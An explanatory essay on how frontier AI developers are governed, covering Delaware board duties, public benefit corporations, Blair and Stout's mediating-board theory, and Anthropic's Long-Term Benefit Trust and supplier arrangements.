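# Mediating boards and stakeholder balancing in the governance of frontier AI developers

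## Boards, their duties and the legal forms AI developers use

Corporate governance is the rules and customs that determine who runs a company, who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. It has become contentious at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some have bound their directors in writing to pursue more than profit. The main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each is a for-profit company with a stated mission to benefit humanity, and at each a body other than the ordinary investors chooses most or all of the directors. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it was set to become the most valuable "public benefit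 corporation", a legal form explained below, and would probably spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

In 1999 the economist Margaret Blair and the law professor Lynn Stout, writing about ordinary corporations, argued that a board is best seen as a neutral mediator among everyone who commits resources to the firm, not as the shareholders' agent. It is much less obvious whether this view suits a frontier AI developer, whose products could harm people who never committed anything to the company. That depends partly on what the law already expects of directors.

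### What a board does and who elects it

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies, so Delaware's corporate statute governs them. Section 141(a), in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, puts the board in charge of a corporation's business, which it may manage itself or direct others to manage. In practice, directors meet periodically and leave daily business to executives. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves long-term plans and major transactions, and oversees management. The section also allows an exception, which matters for unusual companies, by letting the certificate of incorporation give some of the board's powers to someone else. This certificate, often called the charter, is the founding document a company files with the state.

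Shareholders (Delaware law calls them stockholders) normally elect the directors. In a startup, the shareholders are usually the investors. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) describes the standard Silicon Valley bargain, in which venture capital firms buy preferred shares, which carry special rights, and insist on board seats to protect a risky investment. Those firms often end up with most of the votes. In one case the paper cites, the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% of the startup NetScaler, while a founder was left with 3%.

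A company can issue several classes of stock with different voting rights, so shareholders' votes need not be proportional to the money they invest. Founders increasingly use this structure to keep control after they sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 out of 31. The people drafting a company's charter therefore choose who elects its board, and they can use the same structure that keeps a founder in charge to give a trust or a charity the power to choose a majority of the directors.

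### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

A director is a fiduciary, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as a person who holds power for another's benefit. A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders.

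The duty has two parts, loyalty and care, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Loyalty forbids directors from using their position for their own benefit, for example by approving an unfair deal in which they have an interest or by taking unreasonable steps to keep their seats. It also forbids them from having the company break the law for profit, and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the regulations that apply to it. Care concerns how directors reach decisions. They must gather the material information, read critically what managers give them and take expert advice where they need it. A breach of care usually requires gross negligence, and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages even for that, though not for disloyalty.

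Courts also apply a strong presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest in a decision, and they made it in good faith and with due care, a court will not ask whether it was a good decision, even if it turns out badly.

Suppose an AI developer's board delays a lucrative model by six months for more safety tests, a rival takes the market, and a stockholder sues. Under the business judgment rule, the directors will very probably win if they informed themselves, had nothing personal to gain, and can connect the delay to the company's long-term interests. The same rule would also protect a board that looked at the same evidence and released the model at once, provided the release broke no law.

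The business judgment rule does not protect directors when a majority of the board has a conflicting interest. Judges then generally require the directors to show that the transaction was entirely fair to the corporation, which is a much harder test to pass. Judges also closely review the fairness of major transactions with a controlling stockholder.

### The dispute between Berle and Dodd

American lawyers have argued over whom these duties should serve since at least the Depression. In 1931 Adolf Berle of Columbia wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers may use their powers only for the shareholders' benefit. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in the same journal in 1932 that corporations should serve society as well as make a profit, and that managers could properly consider employees, customers and the public. Berle answered later that year that he did not oppose wider responsibilities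 as such, but that lawyers should not weaken the duty to shareholders until somebody had worked out a clear and enforceable replacement. Otherwise, he feared, managers with duties to everybody might not be accountable to anybody. People now usually describe Dodd's position in terms of stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in what a company does, including its investors. Berle's concern is still relevant, and it applies with some force to a company that says it exists to benefit humanity.

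### Four legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the board, which owes its duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware gives directors wide discretion over how to seek profit, but the State of Delaware describes the duty of loyalty as requiring them to consider which legal and ethical course will produce the best outcome for stockholders. A board can pay generous wages or fund safety research under this standard, since it can usually explain the spending as good for the company in the long run. It cannot comfortably announce that it is sacrificing stockholders' interests for someone else's.

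A **public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company that has stockholders but must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Making a dangerous technology less dangerous would therefore qualify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI, for humanity's long-term gain, as its chosen benefit.

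Section 365(a) of the statute then requires the board to run the company in a manner that balances three things:

1. "the pecuniary interests of the stockholders", that is, their financial return;
2. "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation’s conduct", a group that the statute does not list and that could include employees, customers, neighbours or, for some products, nearly everyone;
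3. "the specific public benefit or public benefits identified in its certificate of incorporation".

This is the balancing duty. The text does not weight or rank the three items and gives no method for trading one against another. Section 365(b) instead applies a standard close to the business judgment rule. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted for this purpose. The statute also creates no duty that directors owe personally to people in the second group, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance.

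*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI and the law, reports that some scholars consider the PBC close to redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who take other groups into account. That seems broadly right for day-to-day decisions, but a sale of the company is different. Since a 1986 case about the cosmetics maker Revlon, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control of it have had to seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held that PBC directors have no such obligation, because section 365(a) requires them to balance competing interests instead. *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to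 Directors of PBCs* (2026), by the law firm RLF, identifies this as the first written decision on the point.

The holding concerns the standard of conduct, meaning what directors ought to do, which is separate from the standard of review, the test a court later uses to decide whether they did it. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), another law firm's note on the case, adds that the court found earlier Delaware decisions "less than clear" about which kind of standard *Revlon* had set. Under the holding, a PBC board choosing between two bids for the company may now take the lower one if it judges that the higher bidder would be careless with the technology, whereas an ordinary board would take a serious legal risk by doing so.

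Directors of a nonprofit corporation owe the same duties of care and loyalty as directors of a for-profit company, but they have no shareholders to serve. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that they owe these duties to the purposes of the charity instead. A nonprofit can own or control a for-profit company, and its directors must then use that control to advance the charitable purpose. This arrangement is common in several European countries. In Denmark, for instance, a foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The arrangement has been rare in the United States since the 1970s, and legal scholars there have studied it little. The existing research finds that such firms are fairly profitable, and that they keep to a mission better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers of the business.

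OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The two boards have different legal duties. The Foundation's directors serve a charitable purpose, while the company's directors must balance the stockholders' return with other interests. At the time of the restructuring, most of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board.

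**The purpose trust.** In a typical trust, a person (the settlor) hands property to a trustee, who manages it for named or identifiable beneficiaries, such as the settlor's children. The beneficiaries can sue if the trustee misbehaves. A purpose trust has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries. The older common law accepted such trusts only for charity, but most American states now allow them for other purposes too. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the settlor must appoint someone to enforce the terms, and a court will do so if the settlor does not.

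A purpose trust can hold and vote stock in a business, although it is not itself a way to organise one. Anthropic and its lawyers describe the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a purpose trust. Its financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Those directors still serve on the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) and owe the same balancing duty as its other members.

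### Who elects the boards of five developers

AI developers with similar missions have quite different legal forms. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to build AI for the benefit of humanity, although Google's parent Alphabet is a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind has no separate electorate within Alphabet, and Meta's AI work likewise falls under the ordinary board of a listed company.

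The two companies with special structures differ in how much say investors have. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation has the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and to replace them at any time, and the OpenAI Foundation confirmed in September 2026 that it still controls the company. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring closely, adds that only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but it is not alone in being able to remove them. At Anthropic, stockholders vote on the minority of seats that the trust does not fill. A single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of that vote, so public investors cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree.

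xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed the most. In 2025 Fan and Nguyen could still treat it as an independent startup whose structure, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, reflected concerns about safety. It is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and in which Musk has about 84% of the votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry.

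Two of the entries below may soon need revision. OpenAI has not listed its shares, but *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that it was considering a stock-market debut in 2027. SpaceX is in talks to combine with Musk's car company Tesla, but *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the terms had not been agreed as of 4 December.

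| Developer | Legal form, December 2026 | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a charitable nonprofit; not listed | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | PBC, with a purpose trust holding a special share; listed since November 2026 | The LTBT elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, and the co-founders' share has 50.1% of those votes |
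| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders' shares carry extra votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company listed since June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk has about 84% of the votes |

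## The theory of the board as mediator

A common view is that directors work for whoever elects them, which in an ordinary company means the shareholders. Economists call this the principal-agent model. A principal (the shareholders) hires an agent (the board) to do something, and has to worry that the agent will be lazy or dishonest. By the 1990s most American scholars of corporate law started from this model and concluded that directors should try to maximize the value of the shares.

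Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, argued that shareholders are only one of several groups that make investments in a company they cannot easily recover, and that boards exist to protect all of these investments. They assumed that people are self-interested and asked what such people would agree to before starting a business together. Cheffins and Williams (2021), in *Team Production Theory Across the Waves*, note that the article is among the ten most cited on corporate and securities law, and quote David Millon's 2014 judgment that it was one of the most important of the previous 25 years.

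### Joint work and firm-specific investment

Blair and Stout started from the idea of team production in a 1972 paper by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. Team production combines several kinds of resources, not all owned by one person, into a product that is more than the sum of separate outputs. Alchian and Demsetz's example, which Blair retold in *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs* in 2015, was two movers loading cargo into a truck. Blair and Stout preferred the example of a group of scientists developing a drug. One finds the active ingredient, another designs the production method, a third works out how to purify it and a fourth tests for side effects. If the drug sells, nobody can say how much of the revenue each scientist produced, because there would have been no drug without all four.

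This makes it hard to pay people properly. If the scientists fix their shares in advance, each has a reason to shirk, because their share doesn't depend on how hard they work. If they decide the shares later, each has a reason to spend time and money fighting for a bigger one, which economists call rent-seeking.

Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one member of a team become a monitor. The monitor pays everyone else a fixed wage, equal to what they could earn elsewhere, and keeps whatever is left. The others then have no surplus to fight over, and the monitor has a strong incentive to watch them. Blair and Stout objected that this works only if the workers are interchangeable. Any competent mover can load a truck, but scientists developing a drug may each have to spend years acquiring knowledge that is useless if the project fails.

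Such a commitment is a firm-specific investment, meaning an investment of money, skill or equipment that is worth much less outside the firm. Blair and Stout gave the example of a marketing specialist who builds up contacts for one company's product. Money is useful anywhere, but it becomes firm-specific once the company has spent it on wages or specialised machines. An engineer who spends three years learning an AI developer's private training software has also made a firm-specific investment, but only to the extent that rivals would not pay for that knowledge.

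### A researcher, a financier and 120 to divide

Suppose a researcher and a financier each invest 40 in a project. Together their investments yield 120, a surplus of 40 over their cost. Outside the project, each investment is worth only 10.

The researcher will invest only if they expect to get at least 40 back. Once they have invested, however, they will stay for anything above 10, because leaving would bring in only 10. A financier who controls the result can therefore offer 11 and keep 109, which leaves the researcher 29 worse off than before the project began. A researcher who foresees this won't invest, and the surplus of 40 is never created. Giving the researcher control reverses the problem, because the researcher could then offer the financier 11.

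Oliver Hart and other economists had suggested giving control to the party whose investment matters most. This protects that party's investment, and it may be the best available arrangement when the other party's investment matters little. It does not help here, because the project needs both investments.

The two could instead sign a contract that promises each of them half. That would be enough if they could also write down exactly what each must do and prove in court whether they had done it, but research is rarely that predictable. Suppose each party can secretly save 15 by doing a worse job, and that this lowers the project's output by 20. With a fixed half share, a party that does this saves 15 and loses only 10. The table shows one party's net gain in each case.

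| | The other works fully | The other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Works fully** | 20 | 10 |
| **Shirks** | 25 | 15 |

Each side is better off shirking, whatever the other does, so both shirk and end up with 15 each instead of 20. If they instead leave the split open and each spends 20 on lawyers and disputes once the money arrives, the whole surplus is gone.

Now suppose that both hand control to a mediator who has nothing to gain from either side and who divides the 120 equally. Each receives 60, which is 20 more than they put in. An unequal split, such as 75 and 45, would also leave both better off. The project can go ahead as long as neither expects to receive less than the 40 they put in, and each expects the mediator to notice serious shirking and respond to it.

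### Why the mediator should be an outsider

Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no contract can distribute exactly the whole of a team's output among its members while giving every member the right incentive to work. In Blair and Stout's explanation, a member of a team of *n* people who receives an equal share enjoys all the benefits of slacking off but bears only 1/*n* of the cost. The solution is to punish everyone when output falls short. In the example, the contract might pay each party 60 if output reaches 120 and only 10 if it does not. A party who shirked would then lose 15 instead of gaining 20, so nobody would shirk.

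But if the output did come to 100, the contract would distribute only 20 of it. Somebody outside the team would have to take the other 80, a role that Holmström described as breaking the budget. Blair explains that this outsider does best when the team just misses its target, a problem that Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal explored in 1984. The outsider could pay the researcher 40 to shirk, which would leave the researcher 25 ahead instead of 20, and still keep 40.

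Blair and Stout answered that the budget breaker is the corporation. A corporation is a legal person that owns the firm's assets and holds its earnings until the board pays them out, and it has no wishes that could lead it to bribe anyone. This solution works only if no group can treat the retained earnings as already theirs, which may be why Blair and Stout insisted so strongly that shareholders do not own the corporation.

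Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout took the idea of the mediator from a 1998 paper by Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, who studied projects in which every participant must make a firm-specific investment. Rajan and Zingales showed that ownership can weaken even the owner's incentive to contribute, because an owner may make more by threatening to sell the venture, along with the value of the other party's investment, than by working. They suggested giving control to an outsider who invests nothing specific but can divide the output and dismiss members. The outsider is paid a very small share of the output, which gives them a reason to choose a productive team.

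Rajan and Zingales thought their outsider resembled the passive shareholders of a large company. Blair and Stout found this odd, since shareholders claim the team's profits and do not normally choose its members. Directors fit the description better because they control the assets without owning them, they can hire and fire executives, and most of them do not work in the business.

### What contributors agree to

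On this account, everyone who commits resources to a corporation gives up control over them, and over the output, to a hierarchy with the board at the top. Blair and Stout called this a *pactum subjectionis*, after the supposed agreement between medieval kings and their subjects. They also borrowed a story from the economist Steven Cheung about labourers in pre-communist China who pulled boats upriver in teams and jointly hired someone to whip any member who slowed down. The labourers submitted to the whip because each benefited from keeping the others pulling.

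Founders take a risk when they make this agreement. Steve Jobs co-founded Apple in 1976, and by 1985 its board had stripped him of his day-to-day responsibilities. Blair and Stout argue that people accept this risk because others would not otherwise commit their money and careers.

In this theory, most decisions are made below the board, which serves as a final court of appeal rather than spending its time dividing up money. The risk of being dismissed by the board usually deters an executive from awarding herself a huge salary while profits fall. Managers and directors also have advantages over judges, since they know the business and can offer trades that a court cannot, such as a larger office now and a raise next year.

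Blair and Stout called this a second-best solution. If a careless board wastes half of the surplus in the example, the researcher and the financier still receive 50 each and come out 10 ahead, which is better than having no project. Blair and Stout also did not promise fair shares. Each essential contributor must receive somewhat more than they could get elsewhere, but beyond that the division may depend on political power inside the firm.

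It is less clear why directors would treat contributors decently. Blair and Stout gave three reasons in 1999. Directors lose their positions if the team breaks up, the law stops them from taking the money for themselves, and social norms encourage people in positions of trust to behave well. The first reason is weak in the case that matters most, when the researcher has already invested. An offer of 11 is then enough to prevent a departure, so a board that cares only about keeping the team together has no reason to pay 40. It might pay more if it will need new researchers next year and expects them to hear how it treated the last one. Otherwise the theory depends heavily on the directors' character.

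In *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board*, Blair and Stout (2001) argued that economists' usual picture of selfish people could not explain why a board free from outside control would do a good job. They cited evidence from other social sciences that people are often trustworthy without any explicit incentive. Whether they are depends on social signals about what others expect of them. The choice of directors and the culture they work in therefore matter more than in the principal-agent model.

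The 2001 article also gave directors a clearer aim: to maximise the sum of the interests of all the groups that bear the company's residual risk, meaning the risk that contracts cannot remove. This can differ sharply from maximising the value of the shares. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes its creditors 100. A gamble offers an even chance of turning the assets into 160 or 20, which would reduce their value to 90 on average. Shareholders should still want the gamble, because they gain 60 half of the time and lose nothing otherwise. The creditors' expected payment, however, falls from 100 to 60. A board that added up everyone's interests would therefore refuse a gamble that a board serving only shareholders would take.

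### The conditions the theory needs

Blair and Stout's argument applies only under certain conditions, and a company can meet some of them without meeting the rest.

1. More than one group must make a real firm-specific investment that a contract cannot adequately protect. If only one person's investment matters, that person can own the business and hire everyone else. If people can take their skills elsewhere at full value, they do not need a mediator.
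2. The contributors must submit voluntarily, because each expects to do better under the board than under any realistic alternative. Blair and Stout justified the board's power by this agreement. Whether their argument extends to people who bear a company's risks without having agreed to anything is a separate and harder question.
3. The directors must have no significant stake in how the gains are divided. A fixed fee is fine. Large holdings of one class of stock are harder to reconcile with the theory, although the PBC statute does not count them as a conflict in themselves.
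4. No single group may control the board directly. If one does, it can use the board to take the others' share, and they will expect this and invest less.

Because of the fourth condition, Blair and Stout limited the theory mainly to public companies with many scattered shareholders. In a private company, a few investors typically choose the board and help run the business, so the principal-agent model describes it better. Blair and Stout counted a listed company as private for this purpose if one shareholder or group effectively controls it. By that test, Meta and SpaceX fall outside the theory, and OpenAI's for-profit company, whose board the OpenAI Foundation chooses, is also a poor fit.

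The supermarket chain Market Basket, Blair's main example in 2015, shows what can happen when contributors do not trust the board. Two brothers ran the New England business together and apparently understood that their families would share its wealth equally. After one died young, the other kept expanding the company, and courts later found that he had diverted some of its wealth to firms owned only by his side of the family. The surviving brother's son, Arthur T. Demoulas, became chief executive in 2008. When the board dismissed him in June 2014, thousands of employees and customers protested and boycotted the stores until the two sides reached an agreement in late August. Industry specialists estimated the cost at more than $10 million a day. The family had first agreed on fixed shares while one branch did most of the work, and then fought over the proceeds. Blair pointed out that a party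 to such a dispute is unlikely to trust a board that the other side controls.

### The legal rules it was meant to explain

Blair and Stout offered their theory mainly as a description of how American corporate law already worked for large public companies, but they also thought the law should work this way. They opposed giving shareholders more power over directors, and giving employees board seats or the right to sue the board, because they thought either change would weaken the board as a mediator.

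An agent must obey a principal, but a board does not have to obey shareholders, even if they vote unanimously to pay a dividend or dismiss an executive. This is the best evidence for the theory that the board is a mediator rather than the shareholders' agent, although shareholders may be able to replace the directors.

The rules on suing directors are also easier to explain if directors serve the whole team. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the corporation's behalf, and any damages go to the corporation, where they also benefit its creditors and employees. Shareholders can normally bring such a suit only over conduct that harms everyone in the firm, such as stealing from it. Once a company is insolvent, its creditors can sue for breach of fiduciary duty, and a 1991 Delaware decision, *Credit Lyonnais*, suggested that directors may have to consider creditors' interests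 before insolvency. The court upheld a board that had refused a risky plan much like the gamble described above.

Under the business judgment rule, courts have allowed boards to give money to charity, turn down profitable plans that would hurt a neighbourhood, and resist takeovers partly for the sake of employees. In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a board could consider a hostile bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community.

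Other cases are harder for the theory. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Michigan's highest court declared that a corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Blair and Stout replied that the real dispute was between shareholders, because Ford was then closely held and the Dodge brothers wanted their dividends so they could start a competing business. They gave a similar answer on the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price, which arises when a widely held company is about to come under one owner's control. At that point, they argued, its board can no longer mediate. This is plausible, but it suggests an odd result for PBCs. Under the Delaware ruling of July 2026, their directors must keep balancing interests during a sale of control, when Blair and Stout thought mediation ended.

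### Objections and later reassessments

Suppose that both the researcher and the financier demand 75. Blair and Stout's theory does not determine how much each should get, because any division that leaves each with more than 40 is acceptable. The aim they set in 2001 does not determine the division either, since the sum is 120 however the board divides it. Supporters of shareholder primacy, the view that directors should maximise shareholders' wealth, also argue that without a single measure of success nobody can tell whether a board is doing well. Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, quotes the economist Michael Jensen's warning that when managers have many masters, "all end up being shortchanged". Adolf Berle had a similar fear in 1932, although he conceded in 1954 that the argument had been settled in Dodd's favour, at least for the time being.

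Bratton replies that directors on a mediating board can still use the share price as an imperfect report card, though it measures only the shareholders' part of the value. Bratton also sees some advantage in leaving the question open, because a board is then free to take ethical concerns into account. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an explanation of why boards have so much discretion, but it gives little help to a director deciding how to use that discretion, or to anyone who wants to hold the director to account.

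Shareholders elect the board, which is a difficulty for a theory in which no group controls it. Blair and Stout answered that these votes mean very little in a company with scattered owners. The existing board chooses the candidates and spends the company's money soliciting votes for them, and most small shareholders do not find it worthwhile to resist, so boards, they wrote, "elect themselves." Someone has to have the vote, and shareholders are a sensible choice because they mostly want the same thing, whereas an election among creditors, executives and employees would be chaotic. Votes may also compensate shareholders for being far from the business and unable to bargain with it day to day.

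This answer was stronger in 1999 than it is now. Many American companies then had staggered boards, which shareholders could not easily remove. Cheffins and Williams report that most of these companies have since dropped them under shareholder pressure. Bratton accepts that shareholders have gained much power but still considers the theory a good description. He also notes that, strictly speaking, Blair and Stout described public companies as they were in the late 1990s, which makes their theory easier to defend but narrower.

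John Coates argued in 1999 that very few boards were independent enough to act as mediators. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, answered in 2015 that reforms after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had probably made such boards much more common. The reply is only partly convincing, because stock exchange rules on independent directors mainly address independence from management. A director can satisfy them while owning a lot of stock or having been put forward by a large investor.

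Stephen Bainbridge wants boards to have wide authority but to use it only for shareholders. One of his reasons was that employees and other groups do not make firm-specific investments, which Gubler considers plainly false, as Bainbridge himself later seems to concede. Another was that shareholders are worse than other groups at protecting themselves by contract, which Gubler doubts. Bainbridge also feared that a board serving several groups would find it easier to excuse misconduct. Gubler finds it strange to trust directors so much less when they consider the whole firm than when they consider only shareholders. A possible answer is that a single aim makes abuse easier to spot, which again raises the problem of measurement.

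Gubler's own criticism is more damaging. He thinks Blair and Stout were right that the board makes the decisions in a public company but wrong about whose interests count. Courts seldom punish a board for neglecting shareholders' profits, but directors still have reasons to pursue them: their lawyers tell them profit is the goal, companies pay executives in stock, and a low share price invites a takeover. Gubler also cites a common explanation of the 2008 financial crisis, that bank executives took excessive risks because they focused too much on shareholders' profits.

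By 2015 Blair was also worried about the courts. As late as 1981 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, said that managers must weigh the interests of different groups against each other. Blair thought recent Delaware decisions were moving away from that view. In *Trados* (2013), which concerned the sale of a company whose preferred shareholders controlled the board, the Court of Chancery treated the corporation's best interests as those of its common shareholders. Blair found this ironic because finance scholars increasingly doubted that maximising the value of common shares was always efficient. Shareholders may not understand what gives a firm its long-term value, for instance, or may profit when the firm breaks an unwritten promise to its employees.

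These objections have less force against a PBC, at least on paper. Its directors have a statutory duty to balance stakeholders' interests, so they need not present every concession to employees as good for shareholders in the long run. But takeovers, stock-based pay and investors' votes can still put pressure on its board.

There is little evidence that mediating boards increase investment. Bratton ranks the 1999 article among the great works of corporate theory of the past century, but acknowledges that it is not a formal economic model and that financial economists have shown little interest in teams. He finds indirect support in Jeremy Stein's models, which show how stock market pressure can lead managers to invest too little. Those models concern short-sighted managers and do not test whether employees invest more under a neutral board. Bratton thinks the theory never became dominant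 because most scholars care more about holding managers accountable, and he says that choosing between the two views is a judgment that ideology is likely to influence.

Gubler proposed testing the theory by looking at how often people choose a mediating board when the law lets them. Founders of a limited liability company can change or remove the duties that directors normally owe. Mohsen Manesh found that about half of the publicly traded limited liability companies and limited partnerships had removed their directors' fiduciary duties entirely. Gubler says this evidence is inconclusive, because the founders may have wanted a mediator or only to avoid being sued.

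Cheffins and Williams found a more useful comparison in Britain, where company law gives shareholders much more power and which Stout called "a shareholder paradise". Blair and Stout had concentrated on legal rules and said little about what companies arrange for themselves. Cheffins and Williams show that these private arrangements can matter more than legal rules. British law starts by giving shareholders the power to manage a company, but British companies hand that power to their boards, which end up with about as much control as American ones.

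## The case for a board that balances, and Anthropic's version of it

Like the British companies that Cheffins and Williams studied, Anthropic has used private arrangements to change how much power its shareholders have. A trust chooses most of its directors, and some of its largest shareholders have no ordinary vote. When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it did not appeal to Blair and Stout's theory, and the reason it gave is hard to reconcile with that theory. The theory can still support a board of this kind, and it gives a standard for judging Anthropic's.

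Blair and Stout argued for a neutral board with ordinary public companies in mind, so applying their argument to an AI developer is an inference. It can now be tested against detailed facts, because in October 2026 Anthropic published many of its contracts along with its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders.

### What each group commits

Suppliers of computing power take some of the largest risks. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A $1 billion rent bill would become a debt of about $1.09 billion after a year, and Broadcom will be repaid only if Anthropic can afford it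 when the notes fall due. Google's funding of Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

Anthropic depends on its suppliers in return. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic may be unable to train its next model or serve its customers if a supplier falls behind, and suppliers may have built capacity that nobody else wants at the same price if Anthropic fails.

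Investors' money becomes firm-specific once Anthropic spends it on training, since the company cannot turn a model that sells badly back into cash. Researchers spend years learning private tools, and those who hold stock also depend on how many new shares the company later issues. The founders have committed their careers and reputations. Customers are committed too, because a business that has built its software around Claude will find it expensive to switch if Anthropic raises the price or withdraws a model. Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

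No one can say how much of a successful model's revenue each group produced. The model needed the chips, the money and the researchers, much as the drug in Blair and Stout's example needed all four scientists. And no one in 2023 could have written a contract that fixed fair shares for 2026, because the company's future products and size were too uncertain.

### What one group could do with the board

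Google sells computing power to Anthropic, competes with it, and owns 13.4% of its stock. If Google could also choose most of Anthropic's directors, it might have Anthropic pay $11 billion for chips that another supplier would sell for $10 billion. As a shareholder, Google would bear 13.4% of the extra cost, or $134 million, but as the seller it would collect the full extra $1 billion. Amazon and Broadcom would expect this and might demand cash in advance or keep their best equipment for other customers.

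The strongest argument for a board that no contributor controls is that when one group controls the board, the others commit less or charge more for the risk, even before anyone has behaved badly. A board controlled by the other investors could issue cheap new shares to its allies and shrink the employees' stakes, or drop research that had persuaded people to join. A board of founders could spend other people's money on projects that mainly interested the founders.

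Some of Anthropic's suppliers have behaved as the theory predicts. In November 2026 Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together paid $26 billion for shares that carry no vote on general matters. Each may have agreed to this partly because its rivals got no vote either. But they may also have wanted a stake in a fast-growing company badly enough to accept whatever terms it offered.

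The argument is weaker for contributors who can protect themselves. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, and the interest on Broadcom's notes rises to 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Well-known researchers can often take most of their skills to a rival, and many customers can switch to another model without too much difficulty. A mediating board matters most to people who have already made their investment and have little contractual protection, such as an ordinary shareholder or an employee whose knowledge is useful mainly inside the company.

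### The reason Anthropic gave

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it was mainly concerned with people who have no dealings with the company. Its argument was based on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who did not agree to it, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic expected AI to produce very large externalities, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as great benefits. It argued that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect the full costs and benefits of dealing with a company, but the general public cannot.

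Blair and Stout assumed nearly the opposite about workers and suppliers: that those who make firm-specific investments need a mediator because they cannot negotiate adequate terms in advance. Anthropic's claim seems about right for Broadcom, which has a long and detailed contract, but less so for a junior engineer. Anthropic built its structure to protect outsiders, and any mediation among contributors would be a side effect.

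Anthropic had already become a public benefit corporation, but it did not consider this enough. The legal form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public, since only stockholders can normally elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no financial interest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the aim as committing the company to safety while still letting investors profit.

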